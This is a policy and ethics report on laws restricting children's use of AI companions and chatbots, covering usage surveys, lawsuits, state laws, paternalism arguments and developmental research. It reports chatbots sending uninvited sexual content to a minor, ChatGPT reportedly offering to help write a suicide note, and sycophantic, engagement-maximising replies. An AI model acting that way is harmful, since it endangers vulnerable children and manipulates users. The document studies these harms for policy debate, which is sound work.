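# Government limits on children's use of AI companions and chatbots

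## What children use chatbots for and why governments are stepping in

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Chatbots built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to reply fluently, came into wide use in 2023, and most American teenagers now use them. Legislators in the United States, Britain and elsewhere are deciding whether people under 18 may keep using them, and on what terms. Nobody yet knows how years of talking to chatbots affect a child's development, so much of the dispute is about whether to restrict use now or allow it with safeguards while researchers study the effects.

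### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a friend, partner, confidant or character in a continuing relationship, either because a company designed it to or because a person uses it that way. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao et al., 2025) contrasts companions, which developers build to form emotional attachments, with older chatbots that followed scripts and supplied information. The older line began with ELIZA, a program an MIT professor created in 1966. A widely used companion platform is Character.AI, where users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, answers questions on any topic.

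The same chatbot can be both a general-purpose tool and a companion, because users decide what to talk about. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas interviewed for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), has chatbots write practice questions for him. Before one of his first chemistry tests, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a child-safety bill, includes OpenAI's account of similar behavior during tests of its general-purpose model GPT-4o. Some testers wrote to the model as if to a friend, with lines such as "This is our last day together."

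Because of this overlap, legislators have to decide which chatbots a law covers, and their definitions differ. California law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes customer-service bots, video-game features and voice-controlled speakers. The lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared twelve state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that most similarly combine human-like features with a lasting relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that covers any bot that simulates human conversation. The wording determines whether a law covers the products that most children use. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws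 around the country* (2026), technology companies have played a large part in drafting the state bills, and some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

These products differ from search engines in several ways. They can take on personas, and the California committee notes that Character.AI's users have made millions of bots, some of which imitate parents, girlfriends or therapists. Companions also have persistent memory, which means they use earlier conversations to shape later ones. They typically collect intimate details and preferences, so a reply tonight can draw on a quarrel the child described last week. Chatbots also tend to flatter users and agree with them, which is known as sycophancy. A 2026 study in *Science*, quoted by the committee, concluded that users prefer sycophantic replies and that such replies increase engagement, so companies have little reason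 to remove them. Finally, a chatbot is always available, unlike a friend who goes to bed or gets bored.

The remaining feature is commercial. Companies that rely on subscriptions or advertising tend to earn more from users who stay, which gives them a motive to keep whatever prolongs a conversation. This is an inference from incentives, and it will hold more strongly for some companies than for others, but legislators have largely accepted it. According to Tobey and colleagues, state laws with special duties towards minors generally require companies to curb features that maximise engagement, such as points or rewards.

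### How many minors use them, and for what

Many American children use chatbots before they turn 13, the minimum age set by the most popular ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. These figures come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety. Among teenagers, 47% use AI in their free time at least weekly, but only 11% of those who use AI enjoy it "a lot", and only 4% of all the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without. The institute suggests that many children treat a chatbot as a tool, like a word processor.

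That survey covered chatbots and companions in a single question, so it cannot show how many children use AI for company. Other surveys separate the purposes, but their results differ widely. The highest figure comes from an earlier Common Sense Media survey, from 2025, which found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion. In the autumn of that year, the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 whether they had ever used a chatbot for various purposes. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

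*How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Children's Hospital survey of how often teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France did various things with chatbots. It included only teenagers who already used them. The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, asked American students about their use of AI in bad moments and reported the results in *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) summarises a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries, but they were aged 15 to 22, so the figures include adults.

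| Survey | Who answered | Companionship | Emotional support or advice | Schoolwork or information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media 2025, in Yu and colleagues | US teenagers | 72% have used an AI companion | Nearly a third turn to one for social interaction or emotional connection | – |
| Pew, in McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17, users and non-users | 16% have had casual conversations | 12% have got emotional support or advice | 54% have got help with schoolwork |
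| Bickham and colleagues | US chatbot users, ages 13–17 | 30% frequently socialise | 31% frequently express thoughts and feelings | 61% frequently research a topic |
| The Jed Foundation | US middle and high school students | – | More than half use AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | – |
| Gallup, in Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | 33% have used AI as a companion | 68% have asked for advice of any kind | 82% have looked up information |

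Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread. A teenager who role-plays with a pirate captain on Character.AI has used an AI companion, but might tell Pew that this was "for fun or entertainment", a purpose that 47% of its respondents reported. The Jed Foundation's question counts some people whom Pew's would miss. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that she turns to a chatbot when she is overwhelmed and that it helps her put her tasks in order, which may or may not count as emotional support.

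The choice of respondents matters too, though less. Pew included teenagers who don't use chatbots. Since 64% of its respondents did use them, its 12% is about 19% of users. That is still well below the 31% in the Boston survey, even though Boston asked about frequent use and Pew asked about any use. It seems safest to treat Pew's 12% as a minimum for American teenagers and the 72% as a measure of how many have tried a type of product. Evidence for England is thinner. YPulse's *Gen Z’s loneliness crisis is driving many to lean on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 39% of 11-to-18-year-olds use chatbots for support, but it attributes the figure only to "recent data" and doesn't give the question, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

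The evidence is firmer for schoolwork, although part of the apparent growth comes from a wider survey question. In 2024, 26% of US teenagers told Pew that they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The 2025 figure of 54% covers all chatbots. Most of this use is occasional. One teenager in ten does all or most schoolwork with a chatbot, 21% do some of it that way and 23% a little. McClain and colleagues found that researching a topic (48%) and solving maths problems (43%) are the most common tasks, while 35% of teenagers use chatbots to edit their own writing.

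In the Jed Foundation's survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, nearly two-thirds used AI both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of distress, NPR reports. Any rule that allows homework help but bans emotional support will have to separate uses of a single product, often within a single conversation. Parents know about only some of this use. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*.

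### The deaths that prompted legislation

Usage figures alone would probably not have moved legislatures so fast. The deaths of three teenagers did much to bring the issue before them.

Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she began talking to Character.AI's bots in 2023. She died by suicide that November. Chat logs that police found on her phone showed that bots had introduced sexual content she had not invited. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told NPR that Juliana at first answered with lines such as "I'd like it if you stopped", and later began to reciprocate. Juliana then confided in another bot about severe mental health problems, which Montoya believes came largely from shame over the earlier conversations. The logs document what the bots wrote, but the link between the conversations and her death is the family's interpretation, and no court has ruled on it.

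Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His parents allege that the chatbot exploited and sexually groomed him. In January 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits, including those brought by the Setzer and Montoya families. The settlements ended these cases without a finding on whether the product was to blame.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025. He had been confiding in ChatGPT, and NPR reports that it offered to help write his suicide note. His family is suing OpenAI. California legislators named a child-safety bill, Adam's Law, after him. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says he died "after coaching by ChatGPT". That description comes from the bill's sponsors and presents as fact much of what the family still has to prove.

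Adam Raine used ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose chatbot. A law limited to products that companies market as companions would have covered Juliana's and Sewell's cases but not his.

Deaths like these cannot establish how often chatbots do harm. About two-thirds of teenagers use them, so some who die by suicide will have used one, whatever its effect on them. The chat logs are stronger evidence than use alone because they record what the program sent to a particular child. They show that the products could generate sexual or dangerous replies to a minor. Research would have to establish how common such exchanges are and how they affect children.

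By September 2026, the litigation had grown to at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children, according to NPR. Some cases involve adults, including one in which the family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died at 36, is suing Google over his relationship with Gemini. Google said that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline.

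### The choice before legislators

State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). An August edition of the same tracker, by Gluck and Fryc (2026), listed 98 bills in 34 states. Far fewer become law. Tobey and colleagues compared twelve laws on AI companions, all of which require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also add duties towards minors. Three of the twelve were in force by September 2026, in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Congress had passed no chatbot law by then, although the House had approved one bill, the KIDS Act.

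The bills draw on four basic policies, and a state can combine some of them. The bluntest is a product ban, which bars minors from using a certain class of chatbot. The class can be as narrow as toys with a built-in AI companion or broad enough to include ChatGPT. A broad ban would have covered all three teenagers, but it would also take away a study aid that most American teenagers have used.

A state can instead choose age-appropriate access, under which minors may use chatbots with limits on design, content, time or memory. Adam's Law takes this approach. Some of these limits are feature bans, which let a company serve minors only if its chatbot lacks listed behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings. A limit can also, in effect, bar minors from a product altogether. In Connecticut, a company may not offer a companion to minors if it can reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of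 certain harmful interactions, so a company that cannot rule those out cannot safely offer it to them.

Monitoring means that parents or the company oversee the child's use, or that auditors and regulators oversee the company. It lets the child keep using the chatbot and relies on someone noticing trouble in time. It also takes away some of the child's privacy, and that privacy may be why a teenager confides in a chatbot. About three-quarters of the American users in the survey by Bickham and colleagues described theirs as "nonjudgmental".

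The last option is to make no special rule for minors and rely on lawsuits, general consumer law and the companies' own policies. The White House leaned toward this approach for AI in general in June 2026, when it declined to impose heavy regulation on the industry. Courts can compensate families and may pressure companies into designing better products, but they usually act after a child has been harmed.

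Every option except the last depends on knowing which users are minors. Most of the state laws impose duties towards minors only where a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit material justifies it. A third of the country's 9-year-olds use chatbots despite the industry's existing minimum age of 13.

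## Paternalism towards children: when the state may override a young person's choice

A law that keeps a 15-year-old off Character.AI for her own good, whether or not she agrees, is paternalistic. Most people dislike state paternalism towards adults but accept a good deal of it towards children. The dispute over chatbots is therefore about which choices a young person may make, at what age, and whether a parent or the state should make the final decision.

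### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. A mother who locks away her son's phone because he asked her to is not acting paternalistically, since he consented.

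Much of chatbot law falls outside this definition. If a boy uses a chatbot to write sexual messages about a classmate, a rule against it protects the classmate rather than the boy. A law against presenting a chatbot as a licensed therapist protects customers from being misled but leaves the decision to them, as does the disclosure duty in the state companion laws. Feature bans are harder to classify. A rule that chatbots may not claim to have feelings prevents deception if a child believes the claim, but if she knows it is a pretence and enjoys it, the rule overrides her preference for her own good.

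Dworkin's account implies that a law can be paternalist towards children even if it restricts only companies, as legislators may argue theirs do. He calls this impure paternalism. His example is a state that stops a manufacturer from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers who have accepted the risk. He contrasts this with stopping a factory from polluting the air, where the victims have not accepted the risk. Restricting the company whose bots sent Juliana Peralta sexual content she had not invited looks like the pollution case, but a restriction to protect a 17-year-old who has read about the risks and opens the app anyway is closer to the cigarette case.

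Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Suppose a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. With chatbots, soft paternalism supports warnings, and perhaps keeping a child away from an AI companion until she understands what it is. Keeping her away after that requires either hard paternalism or an argument that her choice is not really free.

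### Mill's exception for children

The best-known case against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." He exempted children below an age to be set by law, writing that people who still need others to take care of them "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury."

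Mill excluded children from his defence of liberty because he thought liberty benefits only people who can improve through discussion and persuasion. He applied the same reasoning to whole societies that he considered backward, and used it to excuse despotism over them, which ought to make anyone careful about declaring other people unfit to choose. His reasoning also limits the exception for children, because a 16-year-old whose father can talk her out of a bad idea can already improve through discussion, even if the law still counts her as a child.

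The philosopher Jonathan Parry's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (LSE, 2026) gives competence a similar role. It argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. On this view, paternalism wrongs competent people even when it benefits them. The objection has less force for a small child, who does not yet have that kind of control.

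Kalle Grill (2018), in *Paternalism towards Children*, argues that from about the age of seven, most children have a will that works much as an adult's does, and that overriding it needs a justification. Grill thinks there often is one, because children are less prudent than adults and because interference does less damage to someone with no settled plans for life. Grill also denies that paternalism towards children is always soft. Children know less than adults, but they mostly face simpler choices, and an impulsive choice can still be the child's own. It seems right that a person's age makes a restriction easier to justify without removing the need to justify it.

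### The argument for restriction

The case for state action on chatbots has four premises:

1. Children cannot yet judge the risk.
2. The harm may be lasting.
3. Parents cannot prevent it alone.
4. The state can prevent it, at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises hold, the state may restrict children's use. The premise about judgement separates children from adults. Without it, the other three would also justify restricting adults, since adults can suffer lasting harm that their families cannot prevent.

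### Whether young people can judge the risk

Supporters of restriction often point out that young people's brains are still developing. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* cites *Roper v. Simmons*, the 2005 decision in which the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed by minors, partly because of their "lack of maturity". The article adds that the brain keeps developing into the mid-twenties. If an unfinished brain were enough to justify restriction, the state could keep 23-year-olds off chatbots too. It is more useful to ask which abilities a particular choice requires and when those abilities mature.

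Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Scores for the abilities behind logical thinking, such as working memory and verbal fluency, rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little. The study also measured self-restraint by whether people resist their peers, wait for a larger reward, learn to avoid losing bets in a gambling game and pause to plan before starting a puzzle. Those scores kept rising past 18, and in the United States they levelled off only in the twenties. In Jordan and Kenya, restraint showed no significant link with age. Across the whole sample, age explained only 9% of the variation in restraint, so many 15-year-olds must have more of it than many adults.

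Psychologists call unhurried reasoning "cold" cognition and judgement under strong emotion "hot" cognition. Cold cognition can mature early. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children from the age of twelve* reports that children over about 11 matched adults in deciding whether to take part in medical research, a decision they make with information, time and a parent to talk to. Icenogle and colleagues propose a legal age of 16 for decisions that people can make calmly, and of 18 or later for those where emotion, time pressure or coercion may distort their judgement.

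Using a companion involves both cold and hot decisions. A teenager can decide calmly whether to install the app. But she may face a hot decision every night, such as whether to stop talking to a character who always takes her side when it is one in the morning and she has quarrelled with a friend. Knowing the facts may not help much. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), young people know that companions are fantasy, yet the companions still feel like friends. This is a problem for soft paternalism, because a warning label tells the teenager something she already knows. Homework help mostly involves cold decisions, except perhaps on the night before a deadline.

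Chatbots that express care appeal to many younger adolescents. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) gave 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two transcripts in which a chatbot helps a student whose classmates ignored their ideas. One chatbot says that it cares and will always be there to listen. The other gives similar advice but points out that AI has no feelings. Excluding those who wanted neither or were unsure, 66.8% of the children and 53.4% of the parents preferred the warmer chatbot. Children who preferred it were more anxious than those who preferred the plainer one, and their family relationships were poorer by about half a standard deviation (a difference of 0.2 is conventionally considered small). The children only read the transcripts, and the study cannot show whether family trouble draws children to warm chatbots or something else explains both.

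The parents' answers supply the best objection to the premise. Adults also like the warm chatbot, misjudge risks and form attachments to software, yet nobody proposes to take it away from them. But the premise only requires children to handle these risks less well than adults do. According to *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts*, adolescents can recognise a risk and hold back, but this takes them more effort, and other people's opinions influence their view of risk more. That difference is probably large enough at 13 to matter for companions, but it hardly matters for a 17-year-old revising chemistry. None of this research tested self-restraint with a chatbot, so applying findings about gambling games and classmates to a flattering program is an inference, though a reasonable one.

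### Lasting harm and the open future

One way chatbots may cause lasting harm is by replacing practice in talking with people. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes work by Ha and colleagues, who call this "relational displacement". A teenager who takes every difficult conversation to a chatbot may miss chances to learn the skills that later protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness.

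An obvious objection is that any absorbing pastime, including novels and video games, may change how a child develops, so a state that acted on possibility alone could restrict them all. Supporters of restriction can answer that the route to harm is specific here, because children learn to deal with people through practice with them and cannot have those years again. This argument makes lasting harm plausible but does not show that it happens. How much proof a legislature should wait for is a separate question.

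In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a paper on his theory, describes this as a set of "autonomy rights in escrow", which adults hold in trust until the child can use them. For example, anyone who cut off a baby's legs would violate her right to walk later, even though she cannot walk yet. The trustee must protect these rights from the child's own choices as well as from other people, including her parents.

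Feinberg's principle seems to apply well to AI companions. Suppose a boy spends the years from 12 to 17 confiding in a character that never argues or gets bored. If he reaches 20 unable to put up with friends who do both, his earlier choices have narrowed his later ones, and a trustee should have stepped in. But the same principle can count against restriction. Take a girl whose parents never studied chemistry and whose school is short of teachers. If a ban removes the chatbot that was explaining chemistry to her and she drops the subject, her trustee's protection has kept her from becoming a doctor. Using the principle to decide between these two children requires an estimate of how many there are of each and how hard their losses would be to reverse.

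Some philosophers doubt that a child's right to an open future adds anything to her other rights and interests. Joseph Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that any justified claim made under this right rests on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. Grill asks why a person's options should be widest on the day she becomes an adult, when she might be better equipped to choose at 30. Grill also points out that childhood is valuable in itself. The pleasure or comfort a child gets from a chatbot therefore matters even if it does nothing for her future, and a miserable year matters even if she fully recovers.

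### Parents and the state as rival paternalists

A 9-year-old needs someone to decide for them, usually a parent, so the argument for a state restriction needs to show that parents cannot manage alone. One reason is that they often don't know what their children ask chatbots. *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that nearly one in five young Americans, about 8 million, ask chatbots for mental health advice, often without their parents' knowledge. A 15-year-old boy told Figueroa that without a chatbot he would probably have taken his health worries to his mother.

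If the problem is parents' ignorance, however, the state could inform them, give them better controls, and leave the decision to them. This is a strong objection, and it defeats the premise for many families. But these measures are less helpful to a mother who says no when her son can still use the chatbot on his school laptop and his friends' phones. She can only make him the one child in the class without it at home. The measures do nothing for children whose parents take no interest, or whose parents are the reason they need someone to talk to.

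Mill denied that parents' power over their children is a form of liberty. He complained that people treat a man's children as if they were literally part of him, and argued that because a parent is exercising power over someone else, the state has a duty to watch how he uses it. In *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), the philosopher Peter Vallentyne similarly ties parents' rights to the child's best interest, and concludes that parents have considerably fewer rights over their children than most people think.

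But Mill distrusted the state as well. He wanted it to require that every child be educated to a certain standard, but to let parents choose how. He wrote that a general state education was "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". His scheme could easily apply to chatbots, with the state setting a minimum standard of safety and parents deciding the rest.

A law supports parents if a well-informed, well-meaning parent who disagrees with it can still decide for her child, and replaces them if she cannot. A safe default setting that parents can change supports them, but a ban replaces them, because it applies even when a father judges that a companion is helping his shy son. The state should sometimes override parents. No parent may authorise a company to send a child sexual messages, just as no parent may waive the rules on lead in toys. Beyond such cases, a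 law that replaces parents needs better evidence than one that supports them, because the state knows less about the particular child than the parents do.

Parents' authority can also endanger a child, so supporting parents is not always the gentler policy. Writing about social media, Bagattini (2025) argues in *Leave them kids alone?* that interference with children is legitimate when it is open, has a clear purpose and can be challenged. On this view, the state should prevent both platforms and parents from holding arbitrary power over a child. Bagattini's suggestions include children's ombudspersons and councils, which would give some substance to the right to be heard in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Blanket age limits do badly by this standard. A 12-year-old could probably challenge little in practice, and Bagattini concedes that a feedback form would not really check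 anyone's power.

### What a restriction costs

The remaining premise is that the state can prevent the harm without unacceptable side effects. Critics of social media bans for under-16s have given reasons to doubt this, and their reasons also apply to chatbots. Internet Policy Review's *We are giving Big Tech what they want* warns that such bans encourage companies to collect more official and biometric data about children, and lose their effect unless other laws and changed social habits reinforce them. The Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain's *Childhood, Carefreeness and Social Media* argues that a ban also removes benefits, because group chats and video platforms upset children but also help them to learn and to keep up friendships.

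How much children lose depends on the policy. A child who uses a chatbot for maths loses nothing under a rule against sexual role-play with minors, but loses a great deal under a ban on every chatbot. Restrictions on children are also temporary, and Grill accepts that a short loss of freedom in childhood can be justified if it leads to a longer gain afterwards. That calculation tends to obscure the fact that the gains and losses go to different children. A broad ban protects the child who would have become dependent on a chatbot, but also takes it away from the child who would have used it well.

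### Three invented cases

Ella is 9 and has a stuffed rabbit with an AI companion inside. It remembers her secrets and tells her that it misses her while she is at school. The claim about judgement is strongest here, because Ella may well believe the rabbit and cannot have accepted a risk she has never heard of. Her parents chose to buy the toy, and a ban on all such toys would override that choice. But they cannot inspect its software, just as they cannot test its paint, and they may not have known what it would say to her. The state is therefore justified in setting a standard for the toy, including a rule that it may not claim to miss her. If her parents understand exactly what the toy does and still want it, perhaps because she is slow to speak and talks to the rabbit, the state would need evidence of lasting harm to forbid it altogether.

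Daniel is 14 and has spent three months in a romantic role-play with a character on a companion app. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* describes a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which more than a third of chatbot users also sought romantic companionship. Daniel already knows that the character is software, so another disclosure would not help.

Whether the state may restrict Daniel's role-play depends largely on what happens in it. If it turns sexual, the state can treat the company as it would treat an adult who sent a 14-year-old the same messages, and Daniel's agreement is no defence. If the character begs him to stay whenever he tries to log off, it is interfering with his choice, and even a soft paternalist can forbid that. If the app does neither and Daniel enjoys an innocent romance for an hour a day, stopping him is hard paternalism.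 Its justification depends on whether the role-play leaves him less able to have a relationship with a person. He says he would like one, so a restriction would serve his own aim if the role-play gets in the way, but frustrate it if he is practising for one. A limit on his hours would be easier to defend than a ban while nobody knows which is true.

Leila is 17. Her stepfather hits her, her mother takes his side, and she tells ChatGPT about it at night. When calm, she can reason about as well as an adult, and many legal systems already rely on that capacity. According to *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, the default age for consenting to medical treatment in England and Wales is 16, and some American states allow sufficiently mature minors to consent from about 14. But Leila is frightened when she writes, so she is making judgements under strong emotion. The pattern that Kim and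 colleagues found in younger adolescents suggests that children with troubled families may be the most likely to rely on a warm chatbot. They may also lose the most if the state takes it away.

A ban would leave Leila with nobody to tell unless the state also gave her a person to turn to. The chatbot cannot get her out of the house, but requiring it to direct her to a helpline or a child-protection service would help her more than a ban. Requiring parental consent would be worse than either, because her mother and stepfather could then decide whether she may talk about them. If the law also required the company to alert her parents when she mentioned violence, the alert would go to the stepfather who hits her.

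## What companions do to children's development

Researchers have only recently begun to study whether companions harm children, and they are looking for both immediate and gradual harm. A chatbot can harm a child in one evening, for example by sending sexual messages or explaining how to self-injure. It might also gradually leave the child worse at friendship than they would otherwise have been. Immediate harm is visible in the chat log, and a company can often prevent it by changing what its chatbot will write. Gradual harm may not be visible there, because each conversation can look harmless.

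Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. By the second standard, a companion could be harmful to a lonely boy even if he is better off with it than without it. That would be a reason to change the product but not to take it away from him.

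### How a companion might harm or help

The simplest theory is that companions displace time with people. If it is right, teenagers who take up companions should see less of their friends than similar teenagers who don't, and should see more of them again after stopping. Other uses of AI may also displace time with people. Columbia Gorge News reports that some young participants in research on "relational displacement" had asked AI instead of a classmate for homework help, and that others had gone to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner.

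*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) offers another theory, that adolescents learn social skills by dealing with friction. If a girl's joke hurts her friend, the surprise makes her revise her idea of what is funny and work out how to apologise. A chatbot that laughs at every joke gives her no reason to do either. The theory predicts that heavy users will fall behind similar teenagers in handling disagreement, and that a flattering chatbot will do more damage than one that argues back. At present it rests on expert opinion and general research into how adolescents learn, not on direct measurements of companion users.

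Attachment might also turn into dependence. The signs would be that use keeps growing, that the child tries to cut down and fails, and that sleep, schoolwork or friendships suffer. Daily use alone isn't dependence. Knox and colleagues point out that these relationships have no natural end. School friends drift apart or move away, but a companion can remain available for as long as the company runs it. Some adult users feel guilty about "abandoning" theirs.

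The most serious claim is that a chatbot can worsen a crisis by affirming what a distressed child says. If a teenager writes that everyone would be better off without her, a chatbot that tends to agree with users may agree with her. If the claim is right, she would be in more danger after that conversation than after one with a chatbot that challenged her or referred her to a helpline. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign suicidal teenagers to an agreeable chatbot, so the evidence will always be indirect.

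Companions may also help children by comforting them, letting them rehearse difficult conversations and giving them a safe place to share secrets. Neugnot-Cerioli accepts that this could matter most for teenagers who are anxious, isolated or without an adult they trust. If rehearsal works, shy users should find it easier to talk to people after some months with a companion. The theories of harm and benefit could both be right, because the same app that prepares one boy to ask someone out could give another a reason never to try.

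### What the trials found

A randomised trial gives the best evidence of cause because chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The trials so far have mostly recruited adults, and their treatments lasted a few weeks.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these, a joint project of OpenAI and MIT. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. The researchers varied the medium, such as text or voice, and the type of conversation. Neither affected how people fared on average. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, as did those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it.

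The trial was randomised, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the finding about heavy use is only a correlation. Someone having a bad month may have both talked to the chatbot more and felt worse. Since every group had a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include people without a chatbot. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. On average, the companion had no effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A trial of this size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so a large average harm over three weeks is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved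 more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. However, three weeks with an assigned chatbot may not predict what happens when a teenager spends a year with a character they invented.

The best experimental evidence for displacement comes from people who mostly used AI for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use. Those who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (a standardised effect of −0.10), spent more time socialising and met more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help they would normally have got from AI. The difference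 in loneliness remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (−0.16).

These effects are small. The participants also knew what they had given up, which may have encouraged them to go out more or to report feeling better. Still, the trial suggests that practical use of chatbots can replace time with other people. If the same is true of teenagers, a rule that covers only companions will miss part of the problem, because a student who asks ChatGPT a chemistry question has one less reason to message a classmate.

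Companions can also relieve loneliness for a while. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, reviews experiments in which a short session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The review appears on an app maker's website, but it also reports that heavier use over months goes with more loneliness. When a companion eases a child's loneliness, the child may have less reason to seek out other people.

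It is hard to judge how far results from adults apply to children. An adult who has fewer conversations for two weeks loses some company, but a 13-year-old may also lose practice in a skill she hasn't yet learned. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis. Research on adults describes what happens when people delegate tasks they already know how to do, and nobody has extended it to people who are still learning them. On the other hand, most teenagers spend their days at school with people their own age, so a chatbot may displace less of their company than it would for an adult who works from home.

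### What happens over months

Cohort studies, which survey the same people more than once, can cover longer periods than these trials and can show whether chatbot use came before or after loneliness. They cannot rule out that something else, such as a parents' divorce, led to both.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, followed adolescents in China. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers adults in four Western countries, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied American adults who used Character.AI. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* covers students between these two age groups. In the table, a β of 0.10 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on one measure tended to score 0.10 standard deviations higher on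 another.

| Study | Who took part | Duration | Did chatbot use predict feeling worse? | Did feeling worse predict more use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 3,843 adolescents, average age 13 | Spring to autumn 2022 | No (β = 0.018 for depression, not significant) | Yes, for dependence on AI (β = 0.104 for depression, 0.078 for anxiety) |
| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | More than 2,000 adults | 12 months | Yes on a single question about emotional isolation, no on a broader measure of social connection | Yes, on the broader measure |
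| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 adults at the start, 439 at the end | About 12 months | Not directly, but sustained use went with slightly lower well-being | Not tested |
| *Perceived support from AI chatbots* | Vocational college students | Three surveys over a short period | Mixed: support from chatbots predicted less loneliness directly, but also more social anxiety (β about 0.16), which predicted more loneliness | – |

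The study by Huang and colleagues, the most directly relevant to children, suggests that unhappy children turn to AI rather than that AI makes them unhappy. Adolescents who used AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone were more likely to be dependent on it later, while those who used it for information or entertainment were not. The share classified as dependent rose from 17% to 24% between the two surveys.

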